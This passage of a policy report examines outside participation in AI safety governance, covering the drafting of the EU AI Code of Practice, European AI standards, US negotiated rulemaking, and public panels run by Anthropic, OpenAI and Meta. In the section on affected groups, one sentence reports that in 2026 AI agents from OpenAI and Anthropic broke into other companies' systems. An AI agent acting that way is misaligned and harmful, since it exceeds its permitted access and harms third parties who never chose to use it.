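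More than three months passed between the last comment deadline and the final Code. The chairs published no further draft in that time, so participants also had no new version to read at the most important stage.

### Outside evaluation through the drafts

The Code's rule on independent external evaluation, a form of outside testing, changed considerably between the first draft and the final text.

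Under the first draft, companies would let independent experts assess their riskiest models and safeguards "as appropriate", including through tests before release. This wording let a company decide that outside testing was not appropriate. The second draft kept the idea and added detail. In the third, the chairs made outside assessment before release the default, with exceptions, and asked companies to help outsiders study their models afterwards.

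The final Code requires companies to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, with two exceptions. A company can skip these tests if the model is at least as safe, for that risk, as another model that has already passed a full assessment. It can also skip them if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and could not appoint any, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. After release, the company must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model.

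This is stricter than the first draft, because a company now needs a specific reason to avoid outside tests. Companies had opposed this change. The trade association CCIA Europe, whose members include Google and Meta, objected that EU legislators had rejected compulsory outside assessment when they wrote the Act. A non-profit participant also said that industry resisted on this point, though much less than on copyright.

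The exceptions still leave the company with much of the control, because it is the first to judge whether two models are similar enough and whether an evaluator is qualified. Few organisations can test for biological or cyber risks, so a company could easily fail to find a qualified evaluator. The AI Office can question the company's judgements, which is an advantage over a company's own framework.

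It is unclear from the published drafts why the rule became stricter. Civil society groups may have persuaded the chairs, or the chairs may have wanted a firm rule from the start and needed time to work out the exceptions.

### Separate meetings for model providers

The companies that the Code would regulate had their own workshops with the chairs. The AI Office said these workshops were separate because model providers were the Code's "main addressees". The first was on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft came out, and the European Commission named that workshop and the public consultation as the draft's two sources. The AI Office scheduled the fourth workshop for late March 2025.

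The strongest criticism came from two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory in Brussels and LobbyControl in Germany. Corporate Europe Observatory published their investigation, *Coded for Privileged Access*, which drew on interviews with insiders and confidential lobby papers. About 350 organisations could not attend the provider workshops, and sources said the AI Office had not sent them the promised minutes.

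In the larger meetings, participants submitted questions in advance through an online tool and voted on them. The AI Office normally considered the ten most popular, though some sources said it sometimes avoided controversial ones. Participants could not unmute themselves or use a chat, so they reacted to speakers with emojis. The secretary general of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants and never received one. She wrote down the names she saw on the screen and looked them up afterwards to find allies.

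Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. One attendee said the organisers had told them that only minor changes were still possible.

The investigation also found that Google and Microsoft used identical wording in papers to EU governments to argue that large-scale illegal discrimination should not be among the risks every company had to assess. In the third draft, the chairs moved discrimination to a list of risks for potential consideration. The final Code requires companies to consider fundamental rights when they look for further risks, but discrimination is not among the four risks they must always assess. Those are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

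As with public comments, a match between a request and a change does not prove influence. The chairs may have thought that discrimination was better handled where companies use AI for a particular purpose, such as hiring. The campaigners also chose their examples and left out outside evaluation, which the chairs kept even though the companies resisted it. But the unequal access is well established, because the Commission itself announced the separate workshops.

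Companies complained too. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach", and both Google and Microsoft argued that the Code went beyond the AI Act. Google told the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. This was true of the plenary but not of the workshops. Euronews (2025) reported that the American government also wrote to the Commission to oppose the Code.

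Another complaint concerned the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the two campaign groups were taking it to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. The lead firm, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award in late 2024. Insiders said the consultants prepared meetings and sometimes summarised written comments. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that such ties do not automatically create a conflict of interest but could compromise the advice. Summaries can accidentally omit objections, so the choice of who writes them deserves some care.

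The chairs wrote that they were trying to make the process as transparent and accessible as possible and needed more time for consultation. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) notes that some participants praised the process for including so many people but found it too fast and too technical to follow.

### Who signed the Code

The Code is voluntary, so companies had leverage that other participants, such as writers' associations and human rights groups, lacked. If the main developers had refused to sign, the Code would have achieved little. Reporters Without Borders left the process in protest, but others stayed because they feared that the text would become weaker without them.

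By early August 2025, about two dozen companies had signed the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) argued in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of drafting. The Commission needed their signatures, so it had a practical reason to talk to them. But if the last and most important conversations include only the companies that can refuse to sign, the earlier rounds may have little effect on the most disputed clauses.

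Meta's refusal suggests that the chairs did not give the companies everything they wanted. But it does not show that the Code struck a fair balance, because a company that would prefer no rule can reject even a weak one.

### How standards bodies reach consensus

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies, has written technical standards since 1947. A working group of experts writes a draft, and the national bodies comment on it and vote. ISO defines consensus as general agreement in which no important interest group keeps up its opposition on a substantial issue. A single objector therefore has no veto, but the group has to try to resolve the objection. A standard gets final approval if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against.

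CEN and CENELEC, the main European standards bodies, hold a public enquiry when a draft is ready. Anyone can comment through their national body, and the national bodies then vote on the final text.

European standards can also have legal force. The Commission can ask for a "harmonised standard" to support a particular law. If the Commission approves the standard and cites it in the EU's *Official Journal*, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the parts of the law it covers. Companies can comply in other ways, but most will find it easiest to follow the standard.

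### The committee writing standards for the AI Act

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. In 2023, the Commission first asked for standards to support the AI Act. The standards apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and deal with matters including risk management, human oversight and data quality. They do not cover safety frameworks.

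Many of these matters involve value judgements. For example, the Act requires companies to reduce a system's remaining risk to an acceptable level, so someone has to decide how much bias is acceptable. Setting the thresholds in a safety framework involves the same kind of judgement.

Nobody has published a full list of the people making these judgements, and the available counts conflict. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) identified 143 people who appeared to be members, mainly from their LinkedIn profiles. Corporations employed 54 of them and consultancies another 24, together 55 per cent. Academia and think tanks accounted for 16 per cent and civil society for 9 per cent. The Commission put the total at more than 200 experts and acknowledged at the time that most participants came from industry.

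The European Commission gave a different account in a February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, citing a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the committee's experts. The membership may have changed, or some consultants may have described themselves as independent. LinkedIn could also overrepresent people who use committee work to promote their business. Outsiders cannot resolve the discrepancy because the survey results are on a platform that the public cannot access.

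Counting members would not show who has influence. One official on a national committee estimated that about 20 people followed the work closely and at most five wrote the standards. A multinational can also join the national bodies of several countries. An expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had made very similar arguments and turned out to have the same line manager.

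EU law gives four organisations a right to take part on behalf of groups that would otherwise be poorly represented, and the Commission helps fund them. The amounts below are yearly averages for all their standards work, not only AI.

| Organisation | Whom it represents | EU funding a year | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small firms | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on risk and quality management |
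| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 | Mostly monitors the work |
| European Trade Union Confederation | Workers | €366,000 | Leads a group on inclusiveness |

These organisations can argue for changes in the working groups, and some have important roles there, but only the national bodies can vote on the final standard. Civil society participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were influencing the drafts, though one non-profit expert had waited nine months for access to documents.

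In a dispute over quality management, large companies wanted to use an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, which a Microsoft employee had edited. Under that standard, risk means risk to the organisation, so a company could weigh harm to people against its own profit and opportunities. The AI Act addresses risk to health, safety and fundamental rights. The Commission ruled that the standard was unsuitable, and the committee went through it line by line to decide what to keep. The dispute delayed the work on quality management by more than a year.

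The experts who objected were right about an important point, but they also had the support of a public authority that could refuse to approve the result. Without that support, the companies might have been able to wait until the critics ran out of time or money.

### Delays and the state of the standards in late 2026

The standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline. In *What happened*, adamleonsmith blames the complexity of the task, limited resources, new requirements that no existing standard covered, and the difficulty of reaching consensus in one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory.

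In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to have a small group of experts already active in the committee finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards ready by the end of 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). According to the law firm CMS, the changes also removed a stage before publication, and several committee members warned that the changes could undermine consensus. A small group is quicker, but it favours people who can attend constantly, who are more likely to work for large companies.

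EU legislators also gave the committee more time. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* explains that they postponed most rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products to August 2028, partly so that the standards could be ready first. Slow consensus on the standards therefore helped delay the protections in those rules.

The Commission cited the first harmonised standard for the Act, EN 18286, in October 2026. It covers quality management, the subject of the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) notes that companies following the standard are presumed to meet the Act's quality management requirements.

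Secrecy remains in dispute. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025, asking for the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients and the minutes of meetings. The Commission answered that it did not hold most of this information and that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of the standards bodies, which sell standards. It also refused to apply the conflict-of-interest rules it uses for its own expert groups, saying they would exclude AI companies whose expertise the committee needs.

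The last argument is a good reason for not banning company experts, but not for hiding from the public who employs them. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote in April 2026 that important questions about transparency were still open. She asked the Commission on 27 November to address them, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

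### Negotiated rulemaking in the United States

American agencies have tried a more demanding form of joint drafting since the early 1980s. Philip Harter, a lawyer who helped develop the idea, argued that if the opposing sides negotiated a rule before an agency proposed it, the agency would finish sooner and face fewer lawsuits.

Under the Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990, an agency considers whether a rule would significantly affect a limited number of identifiable interests, and whether it can find people to represent them who will negotiate in good faith. It then announces the proposed committee, and anyone who feels unrepresented can apply to join. The committee normally has no more than 25 members, including the agency, and a neutral facilitator runs the meetings. Consensus means every interest agrees, unless the committee chooses another definition. If the members reach consensus,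 the agency uses their text as its proposal as far as the law allows, and then takes public comments as usual.

Each member can therefore block consensus, though not the rule. If the talks fail, the agency can write its own.

The political scientist Cary Coglianese tested Harter's two promises in *Assessing Consensus* (1997) by comparing the negotiated rules of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) with its other rules.

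| | Negotiated rules | Comparison rules |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to complete | 2.8 years | 3.0 years |
| Share challenged in court | 50% (6 of 12) | 26% |

On these figures, negotiation saved about two months and did not prevent lawsuits. Coglianese suggested that it could even create new conflicts, such as arguments over who should be on the committee and whether the agency had kept to the agreement.

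In *Assessing the Assessors* (2000), Harter objected to how Coglianese had dated the rules and to his inclusion of some that did not come from a completed negotiation. By Harter's calculation, negotiation reduced the time taken to make a rule by about a third. He also argued that simply counting the lawsuits overstated their seriousness, because some ended quickly or concerned points the committee had not agreed on.

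A rule on cleaner petrol shows why the count is hard to interpret. Refiners, environmental groups and others reached an agreement in 1991. The EPA later added a requirement that favoured ethanol, and the oil industry challenged it in court and won. The negotiators had never accepted that requirement, though one could still call the lawsuit a failure of negotiation because the agreement did not keep the parties out of court.

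Harter's approach is reasonable for someone who wants to know what a successful negotiation achieves. An agency deciding whether to start one also needs to count the failures, because it cannot know in advance which talks will collapse. Coglianese's figures are more useful for that decision, but they cover only 12 rules, so a single lawsuit changes the share challenged in court by about eight percentage points. Agencies also chose which rules to negotiate, and they may have picked easy ones, where agreement was likely anyway, or especially contentious ones that would have ended in court under any procedure.

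Laura Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin (2000) interviewed people who had worked on eight negotiated and six conventional EPA rules. Those who had negotiated were more satisfied and reported learning more. This is a benefit, but they may have been satisfied because they got what they wanted at the expense of people who were not in the negotiations.

None of these measures shows whether the rules reduced pollution. An AI company could make the same mistake if it judged a joint drafting process by how quickly the group agreed or how few members complained. A vague threshold is easy to agree on and unlikely to draw complaints, but would do little to prevent a catastrophe.

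### What an AI company could borrow

A company could have someone independent write the first draft of a disputed clause, as the EU did, and let its board accept or reject the result. Whoever writes the draft decides which options everyone else discusses, so this would give outsiders more influence than a late request for comments. If the company also met separately with customers or rival developers, it could publish notes of those meetings and meet its critics just as early. It could also require consultants to name their clients.

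The American test of whether a subject is suitable for negotiation would also help. The terms on which external reviewers see confidential evidence are a good candidate. The main interested parties are the reviewers, the company's security and legal staff, its business partners and the readers who rely on the reviews, a group small enough to negotiate together. The threshold for biological weapons is much less suitable, because almost everyone has an interest in it and no committee could bargain on everyone's behalf. Experts could help only with its technical wording.

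Joint drafting is also too slow for routine amendments. The EU Code took more than nine months from the first plenary to the final text, about twice as long as Anthropic took to go through five versions of its RSP. A company could reserve joint drafting for complete rewrites or decisions to abandon a central promise.

Participants in an AI company's process would have no vote on the final text and nobody to appeal to, so the board could change a clause they had agreed and adopt it the same day. By contrast, a member of an American negotiating committee can withhold agreement, comment on the proposal and then challenge the rule in court. In Europe, national bodies vote on standards, and a group without a vote can still complain to the Ombudsman.

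The company could promise to submit the agreed text to its board unchanged and to publish its reasons if it departs from it. Participants should also get the right, in writing, to publish the agreed text and their objections to any changes.

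## Panels and surveys of the public

Open comment periods mostly attract people who know about them and have time to write. To hear from everyone else, a company can recruit a group that resembles the population, pay its members and ask for their views. AI developers have tried this several times since 2023, nearly always to find out how people want chatbots to behave. None appears to have asked a panel of the public about the text of a safety framework.

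### From a sample to a policy

The organisers first decide whose views they want, such as those of all adults in one country. A polling firm then recruits people who match that population on characteristics such as age, sex and income. Most firms draw on volunteers who have signed up to take surveys, so the selection is rarely random. The organisers can partly correct for this by weighting the answers. If young men are half as common in the sample as in the country, each young man's answer counts twice.

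An ordinary survey records what people already think, which is of limited use when they have never considered the question. In a deliberative panel, participants read a briefing, discuss it in small groups and question experts before giving their views. The best-known version is Deliberative Polling, developed by James Fishkin of Stanford University, which measures opinions before and after deliberation. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) links the resulting changes of opinion to participants adopting well-reasoned arguments. This is some evidence that they do not simply follow the most confident speaker.

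The organisers of a panel or survey have to turn its results into rules. Anthropic has had participants vote on written statements, which gives the organisers wording they can use. OpenAI has had participants judge examples, which is easier for them but leaves the organisers to work out what rule the judgements imply.

### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic trains its models partly with Constitutional AI. The company writes a list of principles, known as a constitution, and an AI uses them to judge which of two answers is better. Those judgements help train the model. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate a constitution more easily than the opaque choices of crowdworkers.

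In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input into technology, asked Americans to write a constitution for an AI model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that they recruited 1,002 adults who matched the US population on age, gender, income and region. They excluded people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with family or friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. The filter made the answers more useful, but it excluded the people who knew least about a technology that will affect them too.

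Participants used a version of Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The organisers supplied the first 21 statements, and participants had to vote on 30 before they could contribute. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant entries, which left 275 statements. They also removed requests that a constitution could not fulfil, such as one for the AI to report illegal activity. A company consulting on a safety framework would have to keep such requests, because a framework covers what the company does as well as what the model says.

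To choose among the statements, the organisers sorted voters into two groups by how they had voted. They scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. If 90 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of the other agreed, the statement would score 0.72, just below the effective cut-off of 0.723. If everyone in the larger group and half of the smaller group agreed, it would score only 0.5, even though about 82 per cent of all voters supported it.

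*Alignment as Jurisprudence* cautions that this process involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly addresses that concern, because a statement fails if either group largely rejects it. But it protects only people who vote alike and are numerous enough to form one of the groups, so a small religious community, for example, would have no score of its own.

The organisers kept enough statements to cover 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution, so that they could compare models trained on the two constitutions. They merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions. "AI should be respectful", for example, became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The two constitutions shared about half of their concepts. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it described good behaviour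 more often than it prohibited bad behaviour.

Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language and knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Social bias, in nine categories | Lower in all nine | Higher in all nine |
| Helpfulness score | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
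| Harmlessness score | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The last two rows are based on people's choices between pairs of models. The difference in helpfulness was not statistically significant, and the difference in harmlessness was barely significant. Huang and colleagues label the last measure "harmfulness" in one place, so it is unclear which model people found safer.

The two models also differed in style. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model with the public constitution explained why scientists believe it was real, while the other declined to answer. But the public model seems to have declined to give political opinions more often, and its answers were slightly less representative of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal.

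The comparison suggests that public input need not make a model less capable. It does not show that public input improved the model, because Anthropic's staff could have written the same principles and obtained the same result. Huang and colleagues also had no direct measure of whether the models followed their constitutions. *C3AI* (2025), a later paper on writing and testing constitutions, noted that researchers had not yet studied how closely models trained on constitutions follow specific principles.

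When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said the exercise had led it to add a principle on respect for people with disabilities to Claude's constitution. The company did not adopt the public constitution as a whole.

### OpenAI's grants and its Model Spec survey

In May 2023, OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave. Nearly 1,000 teams applied. OpenAI said at the start that it did not intend the results to be binding, at least for the time being.

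Konya, Schirch and colleagues had members of the American public help write guidelines on how chatbots should handle medical advice, vaccine information and wars. Participants discussed each subject online, GPT-4 turned their points of agreement into draft clauses, and experts and the public revised them. In *Democratic Policy Development Using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023), the team reported that 75 to 81 per cent of participants supported the final guidelines. The process could be run with more than 1,500 participants in two weeks for about $10,000, so time and money are not strong reasons for a large AI company to avoid trying it.

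OpenAI reviewed the ten projects in January 2024 and reported that people's views could change often, that teams struggled to recruit people with little internet access, and that seeking consensus could hide disagreements. It also set up a team to collect public input on its models' behaviour. By February 2025, OpenAI had run pilot studies with about 1,000 people.

OpenAI surveyed another group of about 1,000 people on matters covered by the Model Spec, its rules for model behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), the participants lived in 19 countries, about a third in the United States, and all could read English. Each participant ranked four possible responses to each of five to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained their choices. They did not read the Model Spec itself.

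OpenAI then had a model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time, and most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories or pseudoscience. The figure depends on how the model interpreted the document, and OpenAI acknowledged that the model's earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced its interpretation, which may have made participants' views look closer to the Model Spec than they were.

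OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into amendments. In one, a model looked for patterns, proposed new wording and tested whether it brought the rankings closer to the participants' choices. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed that participants would want the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the automated method missed this.

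The proposals then went through OpenAI's internal review. The vendor site OwnYourAI describes three of the outcomes in OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025).

| Proposal | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| State that political content for a broad audience is allowed, whatever the party or candidate, unless it exploits people's characteristics to manipulate them | Adopted | It clarified an existing rule |
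| Allow more political content tailored to particular people | Not adopted | It could enable individual targeting on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | It needed more research and product work on safeguards |

OpenAI found clarifications easier to accept than changes of policy, as American regulators do with public comments. It also warned that it was less likely to adopt proposals affecting rules higher in its hierarchy of instructions, especially those it sets for the whole platform. This caution is reasonable because a popular but dangerous change to those rules could do the most harm, but it also means the public has the least influence over them, even though they are the most important.

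People surveyed without discussion can overlook risks. Many participants supported the proposal on erotica, but OpenAI acknowledged that they had judged such content without weighing children's safety or emotional reliance on the chatbot. A few months later, OpenAI's expert council on well-being unanimously opposed a similar feature on nearly the same grounds. Hearing those arguments might have changed participants' views, or they might have decided that adults should be free to choose.

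OpenAI published the data, so other researchers can check its interpretation. But it did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. It recognised that a largely automated process might not seem legitimate, and that consequential changes needed more deliberation and expert input. OpenAI said in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it was continuing to invest in this kind of public feedback.

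### Meta's Community Forums

Meta has used discussion among participants more than OpenAI or Anthropic has. *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (Broxmeyer, 2024) describes Meta's pilot on climate misinformation and a later forum where more than 6,000 people in 32 countries discussed bullying and harassment in virtual reality. Meta held its first forum on AI chatbots over a weekend in October 2023, with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States.

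Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, designed that forum as a Deliberative Poll. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that an advisory committee checked the briefing materials, which gave arguments for and against 38 proposals. Participants met by video in small groups. Software managed the speaking queue, encouraged quiet people to talk and intervened when someone was rude. The groups also agreed on questions for panels of experts with competing views.

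Another 1,108 people answered the same surveys without taking part in the discussions. They served as a control group, since opinions can change for other reasons, such as news about AI. One proposal was that chatbots should use people's past conversations to improve their service, even without telling those people.

| Country | Opposed before | Opposed after | Change in average support, compared with control group |
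|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 42.6% | 56.9% | −1.15 |
| Germany | 49.4% | 62.1% | −0.46 (not statistically significant) |
| Spain | 36.2% | 47.2% | −0.49 |
| United States | 35.7% | 51.8% | −0.60 |

Average support in Germany fell by 0.91 points among participants and by about half as much in the control group. A company that looked only at the participants would have overestimated the effect of the discussion.

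The researchers asked 36 questions and found statistically significant differences from the control group on seven in Brazil, eight in Germany, 11 in Spain and four in the United States. Chance alone would produce about two in each country, so the discussions changed some opinions, though the American result is weak. Chang and colleagues point out that it is also useful to know which opinions people keep after hearing counterarguments.

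Their claim that participants were "highly representative" is harder to accept. The polling firm YouGov interviewed more than 16,000 people, and only about 9 per cent of that number took part. Among the American participants, 60 per cent had already used ChatGPT or something similar, while a Pew Research Center survey that July found that only 18 per cent of American adults had used ChatGPT. The researchers weighted the answers by characteristics such as age and education, but this would not fully correct for an unusual interest in AI. The problem is less serious because users and non-users mostly changed their minds in the same direction.

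Meta has said little about what it did with the results. Broxmeyer, a governance director at the company, wrote that its teams had been reviewing the findings to help plan future work, but she did not name a decision that had changed. Democracy Technologies quoted a Meta official as saying that the company's commitment was real but that it was still working out how to use such input in its decisions.

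Meta held another forum in October 2024, this time about AI agents, which can carry out tasks for their users (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, 2025). The forum had 887 participants from India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, according to Meta's *Community Forums*.

In November 2025, Stanford organised a forum for Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash. The 503 participants, from the United States and India, were comfortable with AI agents doing low-risk tasks but wary of medical and financial ones, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*. They became more open to those uses if the agent had to get the user's approval before completing an action. They also preferred agents to ask about cultural norms instead of guessing. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports these findings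 but names no product or policy that changed because of them. Stanford planned a larger forum for 2026 with more companies.

A joint forum has an advantage over one run by a single company, because outsiders can ask every participating company how it responded to the same findings. It would be more useful for safety frameworks if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also took part.

### Whether the public has advised on severe risks

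These exercises dealt mainly with matters that users notice, such as privacy, politeness and political bias. The most relevant to safety frameworks was a 2023 project in which the Collective Intelligence Project worked with OpenAI to survey about 1,000 Americans on which AI risks concerned them most. OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework later that year, but does not appear to have explained whether the answers influenced it. Participants ranked broad concerns and did not discuss where to set a capability threshold or when to stop training a model.

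Governments and universities have also consulted the public about AI laws. Stanford held a national Deliberative Poll in October 2025, but it focused on proposals in Colorado's AI law, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. That law covers algorithms that make predictions and decisions about consumers.

Companies may have avoided asking panels about severe risks because those questions are harder to put to the public. People can read two chatbot answers and choose one, but they have no such examples to compare when the subject is a catastrophe that has not happened. Some of the evidence is also secret, and a frightening briefing could determine the result. These difficulties are reasons to design a panel carefully, but weak reasons never to try one. Companies may also prefer questions whose answers would not delay a model's release.

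### Who should judge acceptable risk

The best argument for involving the public is that how much risk to accept is a question of values, on which experts such as virologists have no special authority. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* states the principle that people affected by a policy should have a right to discuss it and to understand the reasons for it.

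There are also practical reasons to consult the public. In *Toward Representative AI Governance*, Rose (2026) argues that Americans are anxious about AI and trust neither the government nor technology executives to manage it, so involving the public could help rebuild confidence. In *Let the Public Govern AI*, Siu (2025) argues that ordinary people can raise questions that a company's own teams overlook. Siu is associate director of the Stanford lab that runs the forums, so she has an interest in companies using them.

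In a Reuters/Ipsos survey in September 2026, 73 per cent of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 per cent thought slowing development would be good, according to The Standard's *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data center expansion* (2026). A company cannot tell from these answers how long to delay a model or which benefits people would give up in return, but a panel could consider those trade-offs.

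Suppose a company can choose between two filters for biology questions. The looser one refuses one legitimate question in 1,000 and the stricter one refuses one in 50. If experts agree that the stricter filter would halve the chance of an attacker getting useful help, a panel of the public could decide whether the extra safety justifies the inconvenience, which is a value judgement.

In practice, technical questions and value judgements are hard to separate. The experts might disagree about whether the stricter filter reduces the danger by 5 per cent or 80 per cent. The panel would then have to decide whom to believe, which is partly a technical question, or how cautious to be when nobody knows. The experts also make value judgements when they choose which attackers to consider and which two filters to offer.

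This objection rules out a simple division of labour, but ordinary people may still be able to contribute. In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked a panel of residents whether Harvard and MIT should be allowed to do certain recombinant DNA experiments. None of the members, who included a nurse, an engineer and a nun, did that kind of research. They heard from scientists on both sides for several months, then recommended allowing the work with stricter precautions than the national guidelines required. The city council put their recommendations into law in February 1977.

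The Cambridge panel had advantages that a company's panel would lack. It had months instead of a weekend, and it reported to an elected council that could bind the universities. Its members also lived near the laboratories, whereas an AI catastrophe could affect people anywhere. But they dealt with technical safeguards as well as values, so ordinary people can handle more technical questions than their critics expect if they are briefed carefully and given enough time.

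An AI company could follow this example by giving a panel several options, explaining where experts disagree or are uncertain about each, and letting the panel ask for other options. Specialists would then write the threshold and show the panel what it would mean in realistic cases. If the wording did not produce the results the panel wanted, the specialists would revise it.

A panel could also consider how much more risk a company may take because its rivals do. This question was behind Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its safety policy. Participants would need evidence on whether one company's pause would affect other developers, but would not need to understand the biology of a dangerous virus.

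### Groups that a representative sample misses

A representative sample includes each group roughly in proportion to its size, so the people a policy affects most can have very little influence on the result. If one person in 500 works in a biology laboratory, a sample of 1,000 would contain about two of them. The other participants could easily outvote them every time on how often a classifier may block their questions, even if the laboratory workers were the only ones who understood the harm the refusals caused.

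Workers who help make the models have different interests from the people who use them. TIME reported in 2023 that workers in Kenya had been paid less than $2 an hour to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI, so that the company could filter such material. Safeguards may depend on this kind of work. Labellers could tell developers how the work affects them and where the instructions are wrong, which a survey of the general public would not reveal. Some would need a union or another representative to speak for them, because they could lose their jobs for voicing criticism.

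People outside rich countries may face the same catastrophic risks with less protection. A country with few hospitals would suffer more from an engineered disease, and its government might have no influence over the developer. Meta's 2024 forum covered several such countries. OpenAI's survey included people in Kenya and India, but participants had to read English, which excluded many others there. Huang and colleagues acknowledged that their American sample did not represent the world, and recommended more education and more time for communities with little experience of AI. Combining all countries into a single vote could let a majority in the richest markets accept a risk on behalf of people who would receive few of the benefits.

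Third parties harmed by incidents may not have chosen to use AI. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other companies' systems. The victims know how long the intrusion went unnoticed, what it cost to repair and whether the developer warned them properly, so a company revising its rules after an incident should consult them. Their losses may lead them to demand safeguards that are too burdensome for everyone else, but the company can take that into account after hearing them. It should also keep their advice separate from any settlement, so that nobody has to stay quiet to receive compensation.

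These groups need their own meetings or representatives, and sometimes compensation or a power to refuse. A company could then give their evidence to a representative panel, which would consider it alongside everyone else's interests. If the panel recommended a rule that placed most of the burden on one group, the company would have to explain to that group why it accepted the recommendation.

### Participation for show

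Critics worry that companies will use these exercises to look democratic without giving up any control. In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Sloane, Moss and colleagues call this "participation-washing" and distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. For example, a company may call its data labellers participants when they are doing poorly paid work and have no say over the product. Or it may hold a single workshop and treat it as permission for everything that follows.

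Birhane, Isaac and colleagues warn in *Power to the People? Opportunities and Challenges for Participatory AI* (2022) that participation can serve the organisation that runs it more than the participants, and that it cannot replace other forms of democratic control. One of their more encouraging examples is Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, which collected recordings of the Māori language to build speech technology and kept control of the data. The community could therefore refuse uses it disliked, which participants in a company's survey usually cannot do.

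The criticism applies to the AI companies' exercises to different degrees.

| Exercise | What participants did | Effect that the company has named |
|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Wrote principles and voted on them | Anthropic added one principle to Claude's constitution |
| Meta's forum on chatbots, 2023 | Discussed proposals and rated them | None |
| OpenAI's Model Spec survey, 2025 | Ranked responses and explained their choices | OpenAI adopted some changes and gave reasons for declining others |
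| Industry-wide forum, 2025 | Discussed AI agents and gave their views | None named by Meta |

All four count as consultation on Arnstein's ladder, because the companies kept control of every decision. Consultation can still be honest. OpenAI called its survey an early experiment and published its limitations, and Huang and colleagues released their data and code. But a company would be misleading people if it cited any of the four as evidence that the public had accepted its approach to catastrophic risk, because nobody asked the participants about that.

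Several practices make it harder for a company to use a panel for show. Before recruitment, the company can announce which decision is still open, when it will decide and what it will do with the result. An independent organisation can choose the participants and write the briefing, which critics of the company can check. Sloane and colleagues recommend recognising participation as work, paying people properly for it and continuing the relationship after the first event. They also want organisations to record what went wrong so that others can avoid repeating it.

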